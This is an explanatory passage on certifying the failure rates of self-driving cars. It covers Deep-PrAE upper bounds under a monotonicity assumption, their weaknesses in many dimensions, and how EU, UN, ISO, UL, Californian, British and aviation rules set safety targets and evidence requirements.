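A tester who may have overlooked a group of failures can still avoid underestimating the failure probability by estimating a larger quantity. In Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), Arief and colleagues use a limited number of test runs to mark out a region that should contain every failure, then estimate the probability of the whole region. The region also contains safe situations, so the estimate is an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee assumes that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe.

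### Two certificates

An estimator has an *efficiency certificate* if it meets the relative error target with a number of runs that grows no faster than some power of log(1/μ), where μ is the failure probability. If that power is 2, the number of runs quadruples when μ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². With naive Monte Carlo, it grows by a factor of a million.

Testers of a black box normally cannot prove that an estimator has an efficiency certificate, because a missed failure region can make the estimate far too low without any warning sign. Arief and colleagues therefore define a *relaxed efficiency certificate*. It keeps the same limit on the number of runs but restricts only underestimation, requiring that the estimate fall below (1 − ε)μ with probability at most δ. With this certificate, the pass rule derived earlier still limits the chance of passing an unsafe car to δ.

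A tester can obtain the relaxed certificate without any runs by always answering "μ = 1", which is never an underestimate. The definition doesn't require the estimate to be close to the true value, so a useful certificate also needs some evidence that it is reasonably close.

### Enclosing the failures

A set of failures is *orthogonally monotone* if, whenever a situation leads to failure, every situation at least as extreme in all respects does too. So if a situation is safe, every situation at least as mild in all respects is also safe. One safe run can therefore show that a range of situations is safe.

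Suppose a situation varies only in how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. These are independent standard normal variables, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The car crashes if the two values add up to 6 or more, which has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The tester does not know this rule and has made four runs.

| Braking | Slipperiness | Result |
|---|---|---|
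| 1.0 | 4.5 | Safe |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | Safe |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | Safe |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | Crash |

Because the second run was safe, so is every situation in which both numbers are 2.8 or less. The first and third runs show that two more regions are safe. On a graph, the edge of the area known to be safe looks like a staircase, and all the crashes must lie beyond it. The probability of landing beyond the staircase is 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is a valid upper bound on the crash probability but 73 times the true value. Two more safe runs, at (2.0, 3.8) and (3.8, 2.0), would lower the bound to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, about 12 times the true value.

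The crash also gives a lower bound. Every situation in which both numbers are at least 3.2 must end in a crash too, so the failure probability is at least 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. Arief and colleagues provide a corresponding certificate for lower bounds, which makes it possible to bound the failure probability from both sides.

### From the enclosure to an estimate

The tester can calculate the probability of the enclosure directly when there are two variables. This becomes impractical with more variables and thousands of runs, so Deep-PrAE estimates the probability by importance sampling.

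1. Collect runs labelled "safe" or "failed". They can come from any search or sampling method. In *Operations Research*, Arief and colleagues describe Deep-PrAE as a way of converting versatile black-box samplers that lack guarantees into one that has a certificate.
2. Use the safe runs to build the staircase.
3. Train a neural network g on all the runs, so that g(x) is high for dangerous situations and low for safe ones.
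4. Find the lowest score that the network gives to any situation beyond the staircase, and call it κ̂. Treat every situation with g(x) ≥ κ̂ as dangerous.
5. Find all the dominating points of this dangerous region.
6. Draw n situations from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.
7. Give each draw inside the region its likelihood ratio and every other draw zero. The average is the estimated upper bound.

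The fourth step protects the bound against the network's errors. A network trained to separate safe runs from failures will misclassify some situations near the border, and if it classifies some failures as safe, the bound could be too low. Lowering the threshold to κ̂ makes the network's region include everything beyond the staircase, so the bound stays valid however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network makes it looser.

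For the same reason, the network can never give a tighter bound than the staircase. The network is used to simplify the shape. A staircase built from thousands of safe runs can have thousands of corners, many of which may need their own sampling distribution. A network can cover the same area with fewer flat surfaces.

The network also has to be of a type that an optimisation program can search exactly. Deep-PrAE uses ReLU units, each of which passes on its input u if u is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a unit with output s, the program represents this with an on–off variable z, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

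s ≥ 0, s ≥ u, s ≤ Mz, s ≤ u + M(1 − z).

If z = 1, these conditions force s to equal u. If z = 0, they force s to be zero. The whole network becomes a list of such conditions, and the program then looks for the point x that minimises

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) subject to g(x) ≥ κ̂,

where m is the average situation and Σ the covariance matrix. This is the most probable point in the dangerous region. The program then finds the other dominating points by the procedure in the previous section.

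The tester can't do this with the car, because the car's failure set is unknown. The small network that stands in for the car is completely known, so an exact solver can show that no dominating point has been missed. The last step doesn't require running the car either, because it checks only whether a draw falls inside the network's region. All the information about the car comes from the runs in the first step.

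### Why the bound is rarely too low

Write μ̄ for the true probability of the enclosure. If the enclosure contains every failure, μ̄ is at least μ. An estimate below (1 − ε)μ is then also below (1 − ε)μ̄, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ̄) ≤ V/(nε²),

where V is the relative variance of one draw, measured against μ̄. Sampling around every dominating point of the enclosure keeps V small even when μ̄ is tiny, which is how Deep-PrAE earns its relaxed certificate.

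The certificate describes how the number of runs grows as failures become rarer, so a tester can't use it alone to determine whether 10,000 draws are enough for a particular car. The tester can determine this when the inputs are normally distributed. If the enclosure has r dominating points and the nearest lies d standard deviations from the average situation, no draw can have a weight above r·e^(−d²/2). The outputs therefore have a known maximum, so the tester can use the stopping rule of Gajek and colleagues.

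In the example with three safe runs, the staircase has four dominating points. The two nearest are its corners at (1, 2.8) and (2.8, 1), with d² = 8.84, so no weight exceeds 0.048. About 12,000 draws, which take a computer well under a second, are then enough to guarantee an estimate of μ̄ within 20% at 95% confidence.

Reducing the sampling error would therefore help the tester little. More draws bring the estimate closer to 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, the probability of the enclosure, but the car's true failure probability is 73 times lower. Only more runs of the car near the point where it begins to fail can narrow that gap.

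### Many variables make the bound loose

Arief and colleagues prove limits on how far the bound can exceed the truth, but these limits weaken as the number of variables rises. The next table shows how severe the problem can be in a simple case, where the tester makes 10,000 ordinary runs, all safe, in a world described by independent variables. It gives the average probability of the enclosure, which is the chance that none of the safe runs was harsher in every respect than a new situation.

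| Number of variables | Average probability of the enclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.10% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 15 | 91% |

With 15 variables, a new situation is nearly always more extreme than any given safe run in at least one respect, so the safe runs rule out failure in almost no new situations. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% after the same 10,000 runs, regardless of the number of variables and without assuming monotonicity.

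Ordinary runs are therefore poorly suited to building an enclosure. The tester needs runs that are extreme in many respects at once and still safe, because each one rules out failure in a large region. To find them, the tester must search along the border between safety and failure, which becomes harder to cover with each additional variable.

### The test problems

In their simplest experiment, a problem with two variables, Arief and colleagues gave each method 30,000 runs to estimate probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. At a million runs a second, naive Monte Carlo would take about eight billion years to produce one failure at the lowest of these probabilities.

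The cross-entropy method, fitting a single normal distribution, gave estimates about 50% too low, with a reported error below 5%. We would expect the same result from a tester who found only one of two equally probable failure regions. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The upper and lower bounds from Deep-PrAE contained the true value.

A factor-of-two error hardly matters when the probability is 10⁻²⁴, since no one would reject a car over it. The reported error matters more, because it was a tenth of the real one. In the previous section's example, the missed region is the more probable one, so the same mistake makes the estimate about six times too low.

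Monotonicity is easy to check in two of the other test problems, which involve a random walk and a ball. A random walk that fails when its running total reaches a limit is monotone, because increasing any step can only raise the later totals. A system that fails outside a ball centred on the average situation is monotone if the tester measures only how far each variable is from its average. But the ball has no single most probable failure, because all the points on its surface are equally probable. The network therefore has to approximate a curved surface with flat pieces, and each piece adds a dominating point.

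In the fourth problem, the closest to a real safety test, a self-driving car follows another vehicle whose movements depend on 15 random variables. Nobody can derive the failure set from a formula, so the evidence for monotonicity is thinner. Arief and colleagues show it only on slices through five of the 15 variables, and in the earlier conference paper they describe the car-following failures as only "close to" monotone. If the failures are only close to monotone, the theorem does not strictly apply, so it does not guarantee the bound, even though the bound held in the experiments.

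### Cut-ins and traffic signs

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) applies Deep-PrAE to vehicle perception and compares it with two variants. One, Deep IS, leaves out the shift in the network's threshold and runs the real system on the final draws. It estimates the failure probability itself but has no certificate. The other, an iterative version of Deep-PrAE, collects its first-stage runs in batches, each concentrated around the dominating points found so far.

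In the paper's driving test, one vehicle cuts in ahead of a self-driving car while another follows close behind. The self-driving car uses a simple controller designed to keep a safe distance. Each simulation lasts nine seconds and is divided into 15 steps, with four random numbers per step for each of the two other vehicles. That makes 120 variables, although the paper describes the problem as low-dimensional.

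The perception test uses MicronNet, a neural network that recognises German traffic signs. The researchers took signs that it classified correctly, added random noise to every pixel, and estimated how often the noise made the network misclassify them.

| Method | Cut-in: estimate ÷ target | Cut-in: runs for 20% error | Signs: estimate ÷ target | Signs: runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.0 | 431,210 | 1.0 | 18.2 million |
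| Deep IS | 1.01 | 178,832 | 1.02 | 418,983 |
| Deep-PrAE | 5.33 | 32,044 | 14.26 | 118,370 |
| Iterative Deep-PrAE | 2.49 | 40,231 | 9.54 | 199,372 |

Deep-PrAE seems to be the fastest method, but Arief and colleagues point out that this is partly because its estimates are higher, and an error of a given size is a smaller fraction of a larger estimate. The table also omits the work of training the network and finding the dominating points.

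The savings are rough estimates. The cut-in crash probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so 431,210 ordinary runs would produce about nine crashes, too few to estimate the probability with an error of 20% by any usual definition. The target itself came from a million ordinary runs, which would be expected to produce about 20 crashes, so the true ratio for Deep-PrAE could be from about 4 to 9.

A bound five times too high can still be tight enough for some decisions. Suppose a regulator allowed at most one crash per 10,000 such cut-ins and used the pass rule with ε = 0.2, so that an estimate had to be 8 × 10⁻⁵ or lower. The car would fail with Deep-PrAE's bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, even though its true crash rate is about a fifth of the limit. It would pass with the iterative version's bound of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. A car whose crash rate was a twentieth of the limit would pass with either method.

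Upper bounds are much less useful for comparing two cars. If one car crashes in 2 of 100,000 cut-ins and has a bound of 10, while another crashes in 3 and has a bound of 6, the more dangerous car will look safer. Arief and colleagues developed Deep IS for such comparisons, since competing designs often have similar failure rates. But Deep IS gives up the protection against missed failures, and naive Monte Carlo can confirm its accuracy only where failures are common enough to count.

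That check was hardly possible for the traffic signs. Deep IS estimated the probability of a misreading at about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Naive Monte Carlo produced one misreading in 100,000 runs, which is compatible with a true probability of up to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. Deep-PrAE's bound was about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so we cannot confirm from these runs that it lies above the true probability.

Monotonicity gives little support here either. The images have 32 × 32 pixels, so there are at least 1,024 variables, and the study does not check whether failures are monotone in them. There is no obvious reason why they should be, since a brighter pixel may make a sign harder or easier to read depending on the neighbouring pixels. With so many variables, the chance that one random noise pattern is milder than another in every pixel is practically zero, so ordinary safe runs can't show that other patterns are safe. The bounds for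 signs are better read as cautious estimates than as certificates.

Finding the dominating points was another obstacle. Deep IS used only the first 100, which took 72 hours to find, and the researchers believed there were far more. The Deep-PrAE certificate requires all the dominating points of its enclosure. If some are missing, the estimated probability of the enclosure can be too low, so the tester could still underestimate the probability of failure. The tester would at least know of this risk, because the solver would not have finished.

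The test measures how well correct readings withstand one artificial kind of disturbance, so the estimated probability is not the rate at which a car misreads signs on the road. MicronNet misreads 1.3% of the benchmark signs without any added noise, which is thousands of times the estimated probability. Dirt, glare or a half-hidden sign may also affect the network quite differently from the artificial disturbance.

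Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-Box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-Structuring Importance Samplers*, aim to sample efficiently without a classifier or a list of dominating points by using less rare failures as a pattern for the rarer ones. This avoids the enclosure, but it can work only if the rare failures resemble the more common ones. A software fault that appears only under extreme conditions would break that pattern.

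### When is a more extreme situation really worse?

For some driving variables, it is obvious which direction is more dangerous. If a car following another crashes when the gap is 20 metres, it will usually also crash at 15 metres. It will usually also crash at 20 metres if the road is more slippery, the brakes take longer to respond, or the load is heavier. For a simple controller that brakes harder as the gap closes, an engineer could probably defend monotonicity in these variables from the physics.

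Other variables are most dangerous at intermediate values. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to notice a pedestrian who steps out 28 metres ahead, and reaches the crossing point two seconds later. If the pedestrian starts one metre from the car's path, which is two metres wide, the car hits anyone walking at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. Slower pedestrians have not reached the path yet, and faster ones have already crossed it. A tester who assumes that danger always increases with walking speed, and sees no collision at 3 metres per second, would declare all lower speeds safe, including those that lead to a collision.

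The tester can sometimes fix this by changing the variable. Replacing walking speed with its distance from 1 metre per second makes small values dangerous and large ones safe, and reversing the sign gives a monotone variable. Lighting could be split into separate variables for darkness and glare. But the tester has to know which values are dangerous before choosing the variable.

Even in the car-following problem, the timing of braking might be one reason why failures would be only approximately monotone. If the leading vehicle brakes hard early on, the car behind slows down and has more time to react when the leader brakes again. Harder braking at the start can therefore prevent a crash later.

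The most awkward violations of monotonicity come from the software. A car might recognise a stationary lorry at 60 metres and at 40 metres but briefly lose it at 50. It might perform an emergency stop when a vehicle ahead brakes sharply, yet respond too late when the vehicle slows gently, because gentle braking doesn't trigger the emergency system. Both faults are physically possible. The tester is using Deep-PrAE because nobody can inspect how the car behaves, so inspection can't establish that its behaviour is monotonic.

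The system must also respond to the same situation in the same way each time. If a situation ends in a crash one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of ending without one, and the tester would then clear that situation and every milder one. Treating the software's random choices as extra variables would solve this in principle, but the enclosure already becomes loose with 15 variables.

The remaining assumptions are that the simulator reproduces real outcomes, that the tester knows the probability distribution of the situations, and that this distribution is light-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. Arief and colleagues first proved their results for normal distributions and later covered a broader class of light-tailed ones. Even if all the failures lie inside the enclosure, a tester who underestimates how often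 extreme situations occur will calculate too low a probability for the enclosure.

### Testing the assumption

A single pair of runs disproves monotonicity if one crashes and the other, at least as extreme in every variable, does not. The tester can look for such pairs among the existing runs, or rerun each known crash with one variable made more extreme. With 15 independent variables, random pairs are rarely comparable in this way, but 10,000 runs would still contain about 3,000 comparable pairs. Most of these would consist of two safe runs, which do not test the assumption, so rerunning known crashes under more extreme conditions is more useful.

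Failing to find a violation of monotonicity does not prove that there is none. In the previous section's example, the car crashes when another vehicle pulls out extremely late (X ≥ 4) and, because of an unknown fault, also when it pulls out extremely early (X ≤ −3.6). A tester who has a safe run at X = 3.9 and assumes monotonicity would conclude that every value below 3.9 is safe. The certified upper bound on the failure probability would then be 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the true value of 1.91 × 10⁻⁴. If every crash found so far involved a late vehicle, making those situations more extreme would never reveal the mistake.

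The previous section's check with ordinary runs offers some protection here too. Any failures outside the enclosure add directly to the total, so

μ ≤ μ̄ + P(failure in the cleared region).

The rule of three limits the last term. In the example, 19,000 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of exposing the crashes with early vehicles.

The corrected bound doesn't require monotonicity, but it loses most of the saving in runs. For the cut-in problem, showing that unexpected failures add at most a tenth to Deep-PrAE's bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 270,000 ordinary runs with no such failure, more than eight times the 32,044 runs in the table. A tester who can't do that many runs has to justify monotonicity some other way. That may be possible for a simple braking controller, but no one has yet shown how to do it for a neural network that drives from camera images.

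## What do regulators and standards ask for?

An upper bound on a failure rate helps a regulator only if someone has decided how low the bound must be and at what confidence. Most rules for self-driving cars leave at least one of these decisions to the manufacturer. The European Union's rules suggest a number but let the manufacturer use another. The United Nations rules of June 2026 rely mainly on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

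| Instrument | What the developer has to show or provide | Number | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than manual driving | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an example | Binding, except for the number |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Safety case, safety management, tests and monitoring | No single threshold | Binding only where countries apply them |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criterion and a test target derived from it | Formula for the failure-free distance | Voluntary |
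| ISO/TS 5083 | Evidence from design, verification and validation | A draft compares the mileage with that for driver assistance | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | No pass threshold | Voluntary |
| California's permit rules | Evidence for each of three permits | 50,000 test miles per stage for cars, proposed in 2025 | Permits are compulsory |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers | None in the Act | Binding |
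| Airliner certification | Catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable" | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Binding rule, with the number in official guidance |

### Europe's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

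The footnote attaches no confidence level to this figure. At 95% confidence, a vehicle would need

n = 2.996 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 34 years. At 25 miles an hour it would cover about 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance for matching the American death rate, because 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at that speed is only 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

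The criterion is set per hour, so how strict it is per mile depends on speed. A shuttle averaging 10 miles an hour could cause 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles and still meet it, while a lorry averaging 60 miles an hour could cause only 0.17.

Even Waymo's record is too short to show that its fleet meets the criterion of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At an average of 25 miles an hour, its 271 million driverless miles would be about 10.8 million hours. With two deaths in that time, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly six times the criterion. The record doesn't show that Waymo misses the criterion either, since a fleet with a rate of 10⁻⁷ would have a 30% chance of two or more deaths over the same number of hours.

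The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show, for each safety-relevant type of scenario, that the system does not increase the risk. This is much harder to establish by counting deaths. If the 10⁻⁷ were split equally among 20 types of scenario, the limit for each would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and the failure-free test would grow from 30 million hours to 600 million.

In practice, the approval authority doesn't wait for such a test. It examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management, and tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. The documents must include the uncertainty of the validation results. Manufacturers may use simulation if they show how well it agrees with physical tests, but it cannot replace the prescribed physical tests.

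Some of the requirements for particular scenarios are exact. Suppose another vehicle cuts in, having been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An automated car with belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at current speeds, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the others allow for the delay before the brakes reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. An authority can check this on a track in an afternoon, but a few passes say little about how often the car will fail in traffic.

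The EU has limited the consequences of a wrong approval through its small-series scheme, which lets manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements for automated parking so that manufacturers can sell these systems in unlimited numbers. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and leaves the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged.

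### The UN rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments because countries belong to two different agreements. The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. The Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and takes effect only through national law.

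In October 2026 the UN Regulation was adopted but not yet in force, because countries under the first agreement have six months from notification to object to a new regulation. Neither instrument made a vehicle legal everywhere as soon as it was adopted.

The proposed Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and report on safety after deployment. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft did not prescribe a single performance threshold. In a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said in March that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

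A manufacturer could therefore include a crash rate stated with 95% confidence in its safety case, and an authority could ask for one. But two authorities could accept quite different amounts of evidence for the same claim.

### The voluntary standards

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate, for example when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The manufacturer chooses an *acceptance criterion*, the highest tolerable rate of harm, and converts it into a *validation target* that a test can meet.

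Betschinske and colleagues describe the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. If the system brakes a car for no reason, the car behind may hit it. The analyst works out how far human drivers travel between rear-end collisions and requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than those collisions. Solving the zero-failure bound for distance gives the required test distance without an event, −ln(α)/A, where A is the permitted rate and 1 − α is the confidence level.

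The standard does not specify a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in its example at 67% and say that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. That ratio actually corresponds to a level of 63%, at which the test distance is 1/A and a system exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time. Lowering the confidence level to 63% for Europe's 10⁻⁷ limit would shorten the test from 30 million hours to 10 million, with no change in the vehicle's safety.

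ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of automated driving. A draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues suggests that a "level 3" system, which lets drivers look away until it prompts them to take over, needs about as much real-world test driving as a good "level 2" system, which drivers must supervise constantly. They point out that deriving the distance from a failure rate, as for level 2, would require an infeasible amount of driving at higher levels. The draft's suggestion therefore limits the amount of test driving, but does not provide the same statistical evidence about a system that must work unsupervised.

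UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover and how an independent assessor should examine it. It does not set a required failure rate or a minimum mileage. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. Two developers could follow it and build cars with different failure rates, so compliance alone does not show which car is safer.

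### California's miles and Britain's careful driver

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. In April 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is

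2.996 / 50,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per mile,

or one crash every 16,700 miles. That is about 32 times the rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers in the RAND figures. A car that crashes ten times as often as they do would still have a 39% chance of completing the distance without a crash. For deaths, the upper bound is about 5,500 times the human rate.

At the first stage, a safety driver may also prevent crashes that the software would have caused. The minimum test distance is long enough to detect a car that fails every few thousand miles, provided the developer records every necessary intervention. It is far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so a regulator would need other evidence.

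Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer as a result. The Act does not set a crash rate or a confidence level for these aims.

The British standard is a comparison with a group of drivers whose crash rate nobody publishes. Official statistics include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so the average crash rate is too lenient a benchmark, as the earlier adjustment for alcohol showed. To apply the standard statistically, a tester would first have to estimate how often drivers in that group crash.

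### How aviation supports a figure it cannot test

In airliner certification, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this in official guidance as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. They based the number on past accidents. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

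Testing one condition directly would take three billion hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts that fail more often. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two hydraulic pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Showing at 95% confidence that a pump meets its required failure rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 pumps can complete in about four months.

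Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one failure does not make the other more likely. If one in a thousand failures of the first pump also disables the second, perhaps because debris enters both, the combined probability is at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. Much of the safety work therefore goes into finding shared causes, and the rules forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

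This calculation does not normally include a failure probability for software. Developers instead follow a process in the standard DO-178C, which is more demanding the worse the consequences of a failure could be. For the most critical software, they must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise the program's logic thoroughly. The 10⁻⁹ figure is therefore a design target for the whole system, not a measured failure rate for its software.

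Only part of this method applies to a self-driving car. Engineers can give the car two braking circuits and calculate how often both will fail, but they can't trace a neural network's weights to a written driving rule. Two networks trained on similar recordings may also miss the same pedestrian. An independent emergency-stop system helps if someone can show that it detects dangers the main software misses.

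### Can the parts of a driving failure shorten the test?

Betschinske and colleagues looked for similar savings in road testing. Their baseline was the emergency-braking example in ISO 21448, which assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the test routes are representative. They collected ten ways of reducing the mileage in that example and worked out where each would change the calculation, but they do not claim a single overall saving.

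One method starts from the fact that most unintended braking harms nobody. If A is the permitted rate of injuries, the permitted rate of unintended braking is

R = A / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃),

where P₁ is the chance that another vehicle is close behind, P₂ the chance that its driver then cannot avoid a collision, and P₃ the chance that the collision causes an injury. Suppose the limit is one injury per 100 million miles and the three probabilities are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5. Unintended braking may then happen once per 100,000 miles, and the failure-free test falls from 300 million miles to 300,000.

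The thousandfold saving comes entirely from the three probabilities. If their true product is three times the assumed value, a system at the new limit causes three times the permitted injuries, and counting braking events more precisely does not correct this error. Betschinske and colleagues note that the method does not include the confidence levels of these probabilities, and that the probabilities may depend on the system under test.

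A second method splits the failure into a trigger and a wrong response. Suppose road data show, at 97.5% confidence, that a child runs into the car's path at most once per 50,000 miles. Suppose also that the car avoids the dummy in all 3,689 representative staged encounters, which puts its failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one failure per 50 million miles. The combined confidence is at least 95%, because the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%. Testing this directly would take 150 million miles without such a failure.

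Staged encounters reduce the testing needed only if they resemble real ones, and only for the type of failure they test. The encounter rate may also change with the software, since a car that slows down near parked vehicles will meet fewer children at dangerous distances. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to adjust older data for such differences.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Using the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics, reduces the failure-free distance needed for 95% confidence from 3.0/T to 1.92/T, where T is the permitted failure rate. But this 36% reduction comes from the prior giving more weight to very low failure rates.

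*Sequential testing* lets a developer continue after a failure, rather than start again, without invalidating the confidence. Suppose a car with a failure rate at the limit, T, should pass about 5% of the time, and a car with half that rate about 80% of the time. Under the usual rule, a car passes after 5.5/T miles without a failure, and each failure adds 1.4/T miles to the requirement. Even with no failures, this test takes more miles than the ordinary zero-failure test.

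*Extreme value analysis* uses near misses. The tester records, for example, the closest distance in each encounter, fits a distribution to the smallest values, and extrapolates to a distance of zero, which is a collision. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of ordinary traffic in which the estimates agreed with crash statistics but required much less driving. But the results depended heavily on how the analysts measured danger, and a fault that causes collisions without near misses would make the extrapolation invalid.

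### Should the law require a number or an argument?

Liu and colleagues argue that an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate is necessary to show that automated cars benefit society. An independent tester could put every manufacturer's car through the same simulated traffic and compare the results. Later crashes can also refute a numerical claim by showing that the claimed rate was too low.

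ISO 21448 and UL 4600 have been criticised for concentrating on the vehicle and its faults instead of its effect on surrounding traffic. The criticism seems too broad for ISO 21448, which includes unknown hazardous scenarios, a validation target for the remaining risk, and monitoring after release. The weakness of ISO 21448 is that it lets the manufacturer choose the acceptable rate and the confidence level.

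The UN rules and UL 4600 require a safety case. The practical argument for this is that no one can drive a new car far enough before deployment to show that its death rate is close to that of human drivers. RAND's mileage figures support this argument for cars, and Butler and Finelli's calculations support a similar one for aircraft software. A safety case can include evidence that a crash count leaves out, such as whether the emergency brake is independent, how good the simulator is, and what happens when a sensor fails.

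A required number can also encourage false precision. A developer who has to report a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ can reach it by choosing a favourable traffic model, assuming that failures are independent, or multiplying a few optimistic probabilities. The result looks comparable with another manufacturer's even if the two depend on different assumptions. Supporters of measured rates can answer that an independent tester should set the same assumptions for everyone. That would make the results comparable, but it would not make a shared simulator accurate.

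Similarly, an assessor may find a manufacturer's safety case convincing because both have overlooked the same hazard. In the EU, the authority uses spot checks to establish that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has carried it out. Both are necessary, but a logical argument can start from a false premise. Monitoring after deployment may reveal the mistake, which is why the motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, treats the UN rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

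The two approaches are compatible, since a safety case can contain a failure rate and the evidence for it. The important question is whether the manufacturer has to say in advance which results would prove the case wrong. Suppose 1,500 vehicles, the annual limit under the EU's small-series scheme, each drive ten hours a day. They would drive about 5.5 million hours in a year and, at Europe's indicative rate, cause 0.55 deaths on average. The probability of three or more deaths would be only about 2%, so a regulator could make three deaths the point at which approval lapses. A fleet with ten times that rate would reach that point within the year 91% of the time, but one with three times the rate would do so only 23% of the time. To catch the second fleet sooner, the regulator would need limits on injuries and serious near misses.
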